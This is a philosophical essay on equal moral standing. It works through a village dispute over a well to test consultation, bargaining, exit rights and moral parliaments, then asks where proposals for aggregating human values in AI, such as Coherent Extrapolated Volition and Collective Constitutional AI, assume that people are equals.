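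Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, gave the best-known account of how agreement on human rights was possible. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had asked thinkers around the world about the philosophical basis of these rights. Maritain reported that when someone expressed surprise that fierce ideological opponents had agreed on a list, the opponents replied, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why." The anthropologist Mark Goodale later reconstructed the survey in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018) and found that most replies came from Western countries and that the UN's drafters largely ignored the results. So the survey is weak evidence that the world's traditions agreed, even if Maritain was right about how the diplomats reached agreement.

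The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Six came from the Soviet bloc and Yugoslavia. These states complained, among other things, that the text did too little to condemn fascism and guarantee economic rights, but they did not complain that it made people too equal. The other two abstentions are more relevant to hierarchy. South Africa, where a government committed to apartheid had just taken office, objected that the declaration went beyond generally recognised rights. Saudi Arabia objected to the articles on equal rights in marriage and the freedom to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, quoted the Qur'an in defence of the freedom to change religion, so Muslims also disagreed among themselves.

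No state voted against equality, but the vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Britain, France and Belgium voted in favour while ruling millions of colonial subjects who had no equal vote, most of whom had no delegate of their own in the Assembly. The declaration was not legally binding, so a government could approve it without having to act on it.

The American Anthropological Association had raised a deeper objection in 1947, in a statement written mainly by Melville Herskovits. The association asked how a declaration of human rights could apply to all human beings without merely expressing the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that people develop their personalities through their cultures, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultural differences.

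The warning was reasonable at a time when colonial powers claimed to be civilising the people they ruled. But it is a weak argument against equal standing, because it starts from respect for every individual. If the reason to respect the village's customs is that each villager matters, then the 40 matter too, and the council has to ask whether the custom of the well is theirs or only something the 60 impose on them. The association changed its position in 1999, when it issued a declaration in support of human rights.

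Later agreements show the limits of the 1948 consensus. In 1990 the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, an association of Muslim states, adopted the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam. The declaration states that all people are equal in "basic human dignity and basic obligations and responsibilities", but not that they are equal in rights. It also states that a woman is equal to a man in human dignity and has "her own rights to enjoy". A government could accept this wording and still have laws that give a daughter half her brother's share of an inheritance.

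## Could a procedure rest on a weaker premise that hierarchical traditions accept?

The elder may hear every argument for equal standing and still reject it. The council could then look for a weaker premise that he already accepts. He thinks his low-born neighbours should be able to voice their grievances, he prefers a deal to a fight, and he would let people leave the village. He might also admit that he could be wrong about rank. Philosophers have based a different decision procedure on each of these premises.

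### Being heard without an equal say

Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) describes a society that consults everyone without giving everyone an equal say, an arrangement he calls a decent consultation hierarchy. People take part as members of groups, such as religious communities or trades, rather than as individual voters. Each group is represented by a body that includes some of its own members, and the rulers must weigh what all these bodies tell them before deciding. If a group dissents, officials must address its objection and may not dismiss the dissenters as too ignorant to understand. Dissenters can protest again if they explain why the answer does not satisfy them, and officials then owe them a fuller one.

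Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Only Muslims can hold the highest political and judicial offices, but people of other faiths worship without fear and can rise to senior commands in the army. Rawls imagines that dissent there has won important reforms for women, because judges came to agree that the old rules did not fit the society's own idea of the common good.

Defenders of such a system might say, as Hegel did, that one person, one vote treats citizens as isolated atoms. They might add that people who vote alone think mostly about their own finances, and that taking part through a group leads them to think about the whole community. Rawls reports this argument without adopting it. He says Kazanistan is less just than a liberal democracy and does not treat its members equally, but he thinks liberal countries should accept it as a member in good standing of international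 society.

The system assumes that people are responsible and can tell right from wrong as their society understands it. It also assumes that they have some human rights, including rights to life, personal property, a measure of religious freedom, and freedom from slavery and forced occupation. Rawls deliberately does not assume that people have equal worth, because decent peoples might reject that idea as liberal or Western. He classes the first article of the Universal Declaration, on equal dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration rather than a human right proper.

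Bell and Wang's Confucians could easily accept all this, and so could a Muslim state that reserved its highest offices for Muslims but otherwise left its minorities in peace. The most rigid hierarchy, that of the Manusmriti, rejects even this weaker premise, because the only occupation it gives a Shudra is serving the upper varnas. A caste jurist could still accept Rawls's further requirement that courts treat similar cases similarly, because he thinks an insult by a Brahmin and one by a Shudra are not similar.

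In the village, the 40 would get a spokesman, and the rulers would have to answer him. That is a real gain for people whom nobody has answered before. But however good his arguments became, the rulers could keep the well closed to them as long as they explained why. People also have a say only through their groups. If the spokesman is content with the way his own community treats widows, a low-born widow may have nobody to speak for her. Rawls suggests that people who have suffered abuse should make up most of the body that represents them. That would help her if the rulers recognised widows as a group.

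Many liberals object that Rawls abandons individuals. As Estlund puts the objection, if a state denies people the rights they have against it, it is hard to see how it could still have the moral standing to demand that outsiders leave it alone. Pogge, in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, argues that Rawls's domestic and international theories are inconsistent. In the domestic theory, the imagined parties who choose principles represent persons, while in the international theory they represent whole peoples, so nobody in the international negotiation represents a woman in Kazanistan as an individual.

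Rawls replies that groups can be treated as equals even if their own members are unequal. For example, a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the first has a hierarchy. He adds that anyone who starts from the equal rights of all persons has simply assumed that only liberal societies are acceptable. He also thinks that contempt from outsiders breeds resentment, and that a decent society is more likely to reform itself if they respect it.

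This is a fair reply to a foreign minister who wants to impose sanctions on Kazanistan, but a much weaker one to a Christian there who wants to be a senior judge. She can agree that other countries should respect hers and still ask why her own country will not consider her for the post. The comparison with churches doesn't answer her, because a Catholic who dislikes the hierarchy can leave the Church more easily than she can leave her country.

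### Striking a bargain

Bargaining seems to need no moral premise, since each side only has to prefer the deal to having no deal. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out what two rational bargainers should expect. He starts from what each would have if talks failed, known as the fallback or disagreement point. His solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

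Suppose the 60 and the 40 could dig a canal together that would supply 100 measures of water a day. Each group values every extra measure the same. If the 60 get *x* and the 40 get *y*, and their fallbacks are *a* and *b*, the solution maximises

(*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*), where *x* + *y* = 100.

With fallbacks of 10 each, they have 80 measures to gain by cooperating. If they split the total 50 to 50, the product of their gains is 40 × 40 = 1,600, while a 60 to 40 split gives only 50 × 30 = 1,500. Now suppose the 60 have better springs and would have 40 measures without a deal. Only 50 measures remain to gain, and each side gets 25, so the shares become 65 and 35.

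| Situation | Fallback of the 60 | Fallback of the 40 | Joint gain | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal springs | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 and 50 |
| The 60 have better springs | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 and 35 |
| The 60 also block the 40's stream | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 and 30 |

Two of Nash's conditions are enough to produce these numbers. The bargainers waste nothing, and if their situations are the same apart from their names, they gain the same amount. Measured from the fallbacks, the two groups' possible gains are identical in every row, so they must split the joint gain evenly. (Nash needs further conditions for cases where the possible gains are lopsided.)

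The second of these conditions is symmetry. It is also called anonymity, as the economist Eric Rasmusen notes, but in bargaining it doesn't protect anyone's standing. If the two groups exchanged springs, they would exchange shares, and whoever had the better springs would still get 65. Nash says that symmetry expresses equal bargaining skill. The even split in the first row therefore reflects equal power. It treats individuals unequally, since each member of the group of 40 gets 1.25 measures and each member of the group of 60 gets about 0.83. A group with a single member would also have received 50.

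In the last row, the 60 gain five measures by making their neighbours' fallback worse. Nash's 1950 paper excludes such threats by assuming that neither side can affect the other without its consent, which is true in few villages.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to build morality itself on a bargain of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains the dilemma he faced. If the bargain's starting point is unrestricted, people receive shares according to what Rawls called their "threat advantage", which hardly looks like morality. If moral rules restrict the starting point, the bargain is no longer the source of morality.

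Gauthier proposed that bargainers keep the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the second row this also gives 65 and 35, because each side gives up half of what it could have hoped to gain. His restriction on the starting point changes the result much more. Under his version of a principle from Locke, nobody may bargain from an advantage gained by making others worse off. If the 60 got their extra 30 measures by seizing springs from the 40, they must return the springs before the bargaining begins. The fallbacks are then 10 for the 60 and 40 for the 40, and the final shares are 35 and 65.

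Gauthier defends the restriction on practical grounds: people will not reliably keep an agreement that began in coercion. That is often true, but the 40 might keep a bad agreement for generations if, like the lower castes in Ambedkar's account, they had no means to resist. The elder would then have no selfish reason to return the springs. People with nothing to offer fare even worse, because the theory implies that treating truly powerless people as equals is irrational, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious problem.

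Some philosophers would settle for a bargain without claiming that it amounts to morality. A modus vivendi is a settlement that each side keeps because it prefers peace on these terms to conflict. John Gray defends the idea in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), arguing that people with incompatible ways of life can share institutions without sharing values. According to Parekh in *Varied Moral World*, Gray asks only that a community meet a basic condition of civility, which rules out murder, inciting hatred against outsiders and free-riding.

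Rawls objects that such a peace lasts only as long as the balance of power. His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side thought rulers should suppress heresy and would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. A 50–50 agreement over the canal has the same weakness, since the 60 will want to reopen it as soon as they find better springs.

Still, a modus vivendi has some merit. Nobody has to pretend to believe anything, and people who have shared a canal for thirty years may come to think of sharing it as right. Rawls thought a truce could grow into a principled agreement this way. But the 40 would have to hope that this change came before the balance of power shifted.

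### Living apart

The two groups might not need a common decision if they could live separately. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends this approach in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2021) explains that Kukathas's title refers to society as a sea and the associations within it as islands. The members of each association set its rules and can enforce them on one another, and those who will not comply leave or face exclusion. Norton points out that this freedom is valuable even to people who care little for freedom, because it lets them live by their consciences whether or not they chose their beliefs.

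A weaker premise is that nobody may force another person to stay in a group. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) describes an "exit right solution", in which the state intervenes only if a group stops its members from leaving. A monastery could accept this premise, and so could a church that ordains only men or a village of strict believers who would welcome doubters leaving.

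Other hierarchies depend on the labor of the people at the bottom. If the 40 clear the drains and harvest the landowners' crops, their departure would ruin the 60, who would have a strong motive to keep them in debt so that they can't leave. Most classical Muslim jurists also treated leaving the faith as a crime, so a state that followed them could not grant everyone a right of exit. A tradition that accepts this right easily when it has little to lose can still resist it when its members are most likely to use it.

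Those members are also the least able to leave. Susan Moller Okin argues this about women in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many traditional communities, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry young and learn from childhood to doubt that they could manage alone. A woman who leaves may lose her children as well as her home. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but argue that a right to leave without being stopped is not enough if members lack the capability to leave.

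A group can also make escape difficult without breaking any rule. The blog post *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical association whose members shun one family, and then shun any white person who won't join in. Each member is only exercising his own freedom of association, but together they can maintain something like apartheid, and the family may have no practical way to escape it.

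Kukathas replies to this kind of objection that a choice can be free even when it means losing a great deal, and he distrusts the state, which would have to reduce that loss. According to the abstract of his *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), the role and scope of a right of exit depend partly on the status of the person who wants to leave. His distrust of the state is reasonable, since governments have often abused minorities in the name of rescuing them. But a woman with no money, no schooling and no one to take her in gains very little from a right that only forbids others to stop her from leaving.

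The obvious remedy is for the state to school every girl, protect some property for her and give her somewhere to go. But the state would then be enforcing much of what equal legal status requires, over the objections of communities that joined the archipelago to avoid it. Rawls faces a smaller version of this problem, because *The Law of Peoples* requires Kazanistan to allow and assist emigration. He admits that this right may seem pointless if no country will admit the emigrant, but answers that a right to marry also requires a willing partner. The comparison is weak because an emigrant whom no country admits has to stay in the society she wants to leave, and failing to find a spouse does not trap anyone in that way.

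Villagers who live separately must also make some decisions together. Two islands may draw on the same river, and someone must decide how much each may take. The villagers still need a procedure for those decisions and a view about who counts.

### Giving votes to moral views

A moral parliament gives weight to moral views rather than to the people who hold them. Bostrom (2009) suggested it as a way for one person to decide how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

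In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) have the delegates bargain as if lottery voting would settle the matter. Even a small party then has a chance of winning, so the large parties have a reason to offer it a compromise. After the bargaining, the option with the most votes wins, so an unpopular view cannot win by luck. The delegates can be unaware of this rule only because they are imaginary.

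Suppose a village official is 70 percent confident that people are equals and 30 percent confident that birth ranks them. A parliament representing her views would have 70 delegates for equality and 30 for rank. Without an agreement, the delegates would expect a 30 percent chance that the well stayed closed. The delegates for equality might therefore accept a rule that lets the 40 draw water at separate hours. The 40 would at least have water, but the rule would remind them every day that their neighbours think they pollute the water.

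The parliament assumes nothing about how much people matter. A believer in rank could use it if he has any doubts. If he has none, all his delegates support rank, and using the parliament doesn't change what he does. The low-born villager has no seat, and his interests count only to the extent that the represented theories give them weight.

The more serious problem is who sets the weights. In Newberry and Ord's proposal, they are the credences of the person deciding. That is sensible when she is deciding how to live, but the people of a village have different credences. Suppose each of the 60 gives rank a probability of 90 percent and each of the 40 gives it 10 percent. If the council averages these figures, rank gets 58 of the 100 delegates. But a plain average counts each person once, so it relies on an equal say, the most contested level of equal standing. If the council counted each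 of the 60 twice, rank would get 70 delegates.

The council could ask moral experts to set the weights, but, as Estlund says in reply to Mill, people may reasonably dispute the expertise of any elite. It could also set the weights itself, but then everyone else would live by its moral opinions. Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as "a value-neutral crucible" for compromise. They also admit that specifying it fully may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government, which suggests that whoever designs it would still have to settle many of the moral questions.

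### Are these premises less contested?

Each proposal wins some acceptance by giving up part of equal standing.

| Basis | What it gives up | Who could accept it | Who has most reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | An equal say and equal access to office | Many religious and Confucian hierarchies | People who always get an answer and never a remedy |
| Bargaining | Any assurance that the terms are fair | Anyone who prefers a deal to a conflict | People with poor fallbacks or nothing to offer |
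| Separate communities | Equal status within each community | Communities that can spare their dissenters | People who cannot afford to leave |
| Moral parliament | A person's claim to count whatever others believe | Anyone who has moral doubts and trusts the weights | People whom the favoured views rank low |

The new support comes mostly from people who rank high in a hierarchy, and the new objections come mostly from people who rank low. Consultation would do better than equal standing if the council only needed the elder to accept the premise. But the council wanted a premise that everyone could accept, so a low-born villager's refusal matters as much as the elder's. By that test, none of the four premises is less contested than equal standing as the whole basis of a procedure.

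Consultation and exit work better as minimum requirements. Egalitarians and many defenders of hierarchy agree that rulers should answer objections and that nobody should be a captive, although egalitarians think more is required. A right to a reply and a right to leave are therefore probably less contested than equal standing. Still, a strict follower of the Manusmriti would reject the right to a reply, and a landowner who depends on bonded labour would reject the right to leave.

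Bargaining needs even less moral agreement, and it may be the only option for groups who would otherwise fight. But when the 60 demand a larger share because they have become stronger, nothing in the bargain gives the 40 grounds to object. They would have to say that they matter as much as the 60 do, which is the premise the bargain allowed both sides to avoid.

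## Where do proposals for combining human values in AI assume equal standing?

The developers of an AI system that millions of people use face the village council's problem on a larger scale. Someone has to decide how the system should behave, and the people it affects disagree. Several researchers have proposed combining those people's values, and a few developers have tried it.

The three choices that Baum described also arise here, and designers can't leave them to the AI. They have to decide who has standing, how to measure people's views and how to combine those views. A scheme may treat people as equals in any one of these choices and still fail to do so in another.

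### Who has standing?

The most ambitious proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a system powerful enough to take over the world should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agree. The programmers would get no special authority. Baum quotes Yudkowsky's remark that they "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

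This gives all of humanity an equal say, which is the fourth level of equal standing. Yudkowsky disliked giving wiser and kinder people more weight, which seemed to him like disenfranchisement, so Mill's extra votes would not have appealed to him. But he proposed equal weight only as a starting point. If humanity's improved wishes favoured a different procedure, the AI would adopt it, even if it gave people unequal weight. The village could end equal votes in much the same way.

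He also had practical reasons for including everyone. One was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who controlled the AI. Later, on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to found, he added that people who disagree about particular values might still agree early on a simple ideal, just as two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass can agree to do an experiment to measure it. "Everyone alive" suits that purpose because people are likely to quarrel over who belongs on any shorter list. But fear of conflict is no reason to include a landless villager, who is in no position to fight over an AI. The case for including him has to be that he matters as much as the people who could fight.

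Including everyone means including people who want to harm or subordinate others. Baum sees a case for leaving out the worst of them, just as some democracies disenfranchise convicted felons. But the designers would then have to decide who is antisocial, and he points out that conceptions of madness have changed greatly over time.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from Rawls's conviction that people are free and equal. He asks which principles for AI such people could agree on while keeping their different moralities. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, not to discover the true morality and program it in. Even someone who had found the true morality could not convince everyone else of it, and building it into a powerful technology could lead to domination.

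That is a good reason to keep one church's teaching out of an AI. Its implications are less clear for the elder, who doesn't believe that people are free and equal. Gabriel wants the process to include everyone "willing to cooperate in this venture", and the elder may be willing to cooperate as long as his neighbours accept a lower standing.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the idea in "A Matter of Principle?" (2025). They reject both the view that an AI should simply follow its user's intentions and the common formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because neither standard adequately addresses the need to justify the system to the other people it affects. They would align AI with principles that come out of fair processes, which they think can meet the demands of public justification.

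Here equality applies at the second level, as an equal claim to be given reasons. Larmore's argument supports this most strongly where an AI helps a state to use force, such as by recommending whether to grant parole. It gives less support where the AI coerces nobody, as when a chatbot suggests a recipe. The self-defeat objection also applies, because if the fair process treats the 40 as the elder's equals, he can ask for a justification of the process itself.

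Designers who give all persons equal standing still have to decide who is a person. Baum raises the case of the AI itself. If a sophisticated system had standing and each copy of it had a vote, the copies could easily outnumber humanity. Refusing them votes for that reason would resemble apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. Designers would have to decide whether a thousand copies are a thousand persons before they could apply "one person, one vote."

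### How are their views measured?

Yudkowsky's proposal does not count anyone's present opinion as it stands. If the elder would give up his belief in rank once he knew more, the AI would ignore that belief. Yudkowsky expected the results to shock people. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, some of them horrified that federal law had imposed on every state a view about whether black people were persons. He took such cases as a reason not to build the values of one period permanently into a machine.

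Harsanyi's use of informed preferences handles dissent similarly and has the same limit, because the elder might keep his belief however much he learned. Yudkowsky's version also departs much further from what the elder now thinks. Apart from the commitment to respect itself, Larmore would hold him only to reasons he could reach from his own starting points, but an elder who thought far faster and had grown up in different company might share very few of those starting points.

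Thinking harder may not improve people's values either. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Yudkowsky hoped that growing up together would supply "social forces contributing to niceness", but Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members. The 60 might just become surer of their rank if they spent another century together.

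Developers more commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a system on the choices. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences record what people choose but not why. They argue that this makes the change from accepting slavery to a norm of universal dignity look like an arbitrary shift in taste. They would replace bare preferences with "thick models of value", which represent people's reasons and separate values from cravings and social pressure.

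This would help a low-born villager who walks to the stream because he is afraid to use the well, since a list of his choices would show only that he prefers the stream. But it would not remove the elder's view, which is neither a craving nor a passing fashion, and an accurate model would record that view along with the scriptures that support it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a model should pick out what "most people would recognize as legitimate values". That test counts each person once, but most people in the village recognise rank as legitimate.

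Another way to measure people's views is to let them write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023 to have members of the public draft a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race.

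The organisers also screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. This left Americans who had never thought about the technology without a say, even though it might still affect them.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After voting on 30, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person, though Huang and her colleagues report an average of 34. Even if all those votes had gone to the 275 statements that remained after moderation, each would have had only about 139 voters on average.

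Huang and colleagues present this as one possible route to a fair process, because every participant "has an equal ability to express their views and vote". That is true of the voting, but the Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to keep. It removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements it judged hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Anthropic's account of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives the example of a proposal to restrict AI "from those with a criminal record", and acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

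The proposal about criminal records is an external preference, since it concerns what other people should get, but Anthropic does not give that as the reason for removing it. The rule against hateful statements is more clearly connected to equal standing. Someone who thinks a whole race inferior could take part and vote on everything else, but could not get that view into the constitution, however many people shared it. The organisers excluded such views without excluding the people who held them, as Dworkin would recommend, so they had assumed part of equal standing before anyone voted. A more politely worded statement that ranks people, such as "The AI should advise wives to obey their husbands", might still have got through, because moderators might not regard it as hateful.

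### How are they combined?

Some systems aren't designed to give people an equal say. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a persistent minority soon taught it to be obscene. Baum describes this as a "vote early and often" principle, and thinks one vote per person might have worked better.

Yudkowsky thought that the strength and clarity of people's wishes should count as well as their number, so a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 percent. This protects minorities who care deeply, but it can also give more weight to people with strong wishes about what happens to others. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Thomas Cederborg criticised a version of the proposal in which delegates for each person bargain, as in a moral parliament. If the delegates fail to agree, a lottery gives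 every person the same chance of deciding the outcome.

Cederborg argues that this arrangement gives people who want others to suffer a stronger bargaining position, even though everyone has one delegate and an equal chance of winning the lottery. Suppose that one of 100 people would use a win to make each of the others lose 1,000 points of well-being, while the other 99 would harm nobody. Each of the 99 then faces an expected loss of 10 points, and would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 10 points to avoid the draw. Someone who only wanted a bigger garden could extract much less, because the others would have less to fear from his winning.

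The argument depends on the AI counting wishes about other people in full. Cederborg has since suggested giving each person real influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern her. That would help the 40 in the village, but it would also limit what the 60 can obtain by voting or bargaining, so it needs a separate justification.

The 2023 experiment combined votes by a more cautious method. Polis, the online platform it used, sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues then gave each statement a "group-aware consensus" score, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

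score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose one group has 80 members and the other has 20.

| Statement | Agreement in the group of 80 | Agreement in the group of 20 | Persons who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should be blunt" | 90% | 20% | 76 of 100 | 0.18 |
| "The AI should be brief" | 60% | 60% | 60 of 100 | 0.36 |

More people want the AI to be blunt than brief, but brevity gets twice the score. Huang and colleagues chose this method to guard against the "tyranny of the majority", which it does by giving equal weight to groups instead of persons. If one more member of the small group came to favour bluntness, its score would rise by 0.045. One more supporter in the large group would raise it by only 0.0025, an eighteenth as much. The method still satisfies anonymity, because the groups depend only on the votes, not on who cast them.

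The organisers accepted statements that scored about 0.723 or higher. They chose that cutoff only to match the number of distinct ideas, 95, in Anthropic's existing constitution. With groups of 80 and 20, six members of the smaller group could block a statement that the other 94 people supported, because multiplying the two groups' levels of support, 100 percent and 70 percent, gives only 0.70.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on law and AI, nevertheless describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The paper is right that a principle needs wide support to be included, but a majority can want a principle and fail to get it. The description is more accurate about how the method treats the people it leaves unprotected than about the method as a whole. For example, thirty participants with an unusual religion would probably not form a group of their own, and their objections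 would be lost in the average of whichever group they voted most like.

The method also tends to leave out principles on which the groups disagree. For this reason, the public constitution omitted both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Such omissions seem harmless for a chatbot, which can discuss either view, but they would do harm in the village. If all of the 40 and a tenth of the 60 agreed that everyone may use the well, the statement would score 0.10 and fail. The opposite statement would score zero if none of the 40 agreed with it. The constitution would then contain no principle about the well, and the existing ban would continue. Letting each group block new principles protects a minority from future oppression, but it can also keep existing oppression in place.

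In the American experiment, participants approved a principle favouring "universal equality" and protection against discrimination. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's, and found that they did equally well on tests of mathematics and language. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as disability and physical appearance. Although the public's constitution came from equal votes, the model trained on it, like Anthropic's, gave answers to political questions that were closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservatives.

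In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes judging an AI's answer on a controversial issue by surveying people on each side about whether it fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same percentage of people on every side say yes, and that percentage is as high as possible. He bases this standard on the equal dignity of the people who hold the opinions, and denies that it treats the opinions as equally good.

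Like the consensus score, this puts groups on an equal footing whatever their size, but the two methods can choose differently. Suppose that 90 percent of one side and 60 percent of the other approve of one answer, while 60 percent of each side approve of a second. The consensus score is 0.54 for the first answer and 0.36 for the second, so it favours the first. Requiring equal percentages would favour the second, although its approval is no higher on either side. Stray also describes his aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach together. On that wording the two answers tie, because each reaches at least 60 percent approval on both sides. This looser wording is better, since displeasing some members of one side does not show the other side any more respect.

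In Stray's survey, people say whether an answer represents them, which is easier to grant than agreement. An opponent of abortion can say that an answer presents her case fairly even if it also presents the other side. Deciding which sides to include is difficult. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, and would choose those whose positions are held by many people or have serious consequences for many people. He is reluctant to exclude even repugnant factions, partly because shutting them out of politics may lead to open conflict.

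On this standard, an AI asked about caste might have to present the elder's case in terms the elder would accept. That respects him as a participant in a debate, but it is less obviously respectful to a low-born child who asks the AI whether she is as good as her neighbours. Stray allows developers to build moral commitments into their systems, and notes that the major laboratories already try to prevent racist answers. An AI could therefore explain what believers in caste think while refusing to take their side, but the refusal would come from those commitments and not from equal approval.

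### Limits that no vote may cross

Gabriel thinks designers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices, even those that most of a society supports. He looks for these limits in human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought and which people can accept for different reasons. He admits that rights against violence have wide support but give an AI little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

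Equality raises a similar difficulty. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should not help the 60 beat a man for drinking from the well, but fewer would agree that it must treat him as having an equal right to the water. In the Cairo Declaration, governments affirmed equal dignity without promising equal rights. If designers include only the rights that every tradition accepts, they may leave out the ones the 40 most need.

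A developer who includes those rights anyway has taken a side, just as the village council did, and owes people reasons. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) observes that popular support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just, and that critics could accuse a model that resists prejudice of failing to represent human values. He also warns that treating a model as unbiased because it consistently stresses rights and equality makes one historical morality the baseline for judging all others.

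The developer also decides how much influence a public process will have. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge its models' answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement and changed some passages, but did not adopt every suggestion. The participants could express their views, much like the groups in Rawls's Kazanistan, but the company made the decision. Anthropic's participants had equal votes on the content of a constitution, but no vote on whether the company would use it for the Claude models it sold.

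In "Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment" (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov think that no current method gives people enough reason to accept an AI's verdict on a controversial moral question. They argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions give people who reasonably disagree neither good evidence that the verdict is right nor a good political reason to go along with it. For example, a crowd can be wrong about abortion, and a company doesn't gain a legislature's authority over everyone else by surveying a thousand people.

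But Schuster and Kilov limit reasonable disagreement to views that are compatible with basic liberal values. They can therefore criticise developers for failing to justify an AI's behaviour to both sides of the abortion debate without requiring them to justify it to the elder. This makes their demand more realistic. It also means that they bring in equality before they consider any method of alignment, when they decide whose disagreement a method has to accommodate.

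In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) extend Seth Baum's argument and make the more general objection that combining people's judgments is "not a morally neutral technical step". They add that moral choices are harder to see when they are built into a procedure's design, and they want designers to state their assumptions openly and let people challenge them.

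Baum and Slavkovik have doubts even about anonymity, because who someone is can be morally relevant. A group might let someone order lunch first on their birthday, and people's backgrounds can shape what they understand about a moral question. Baum and Slavkovik also think some decisions should belong to individuals. For example, a user who objects to nudity should be able to have her phone block such images, whatever most other users think.

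These exceptions are reasonable but need a limit. A low-born woman who has carried water from the stream for twenty years knows something about the ban that the elder does not, and a designer might have good reason to give her testimony extra attention. The elder will say that his birth and his knowledge of scripture entitle him to the same. The designer can accept her claim and reject his on the grounds that hers rests on what she has seen and could be made by anyone who had carried the water, whereas his depends on the ranking that the 40 dispute.
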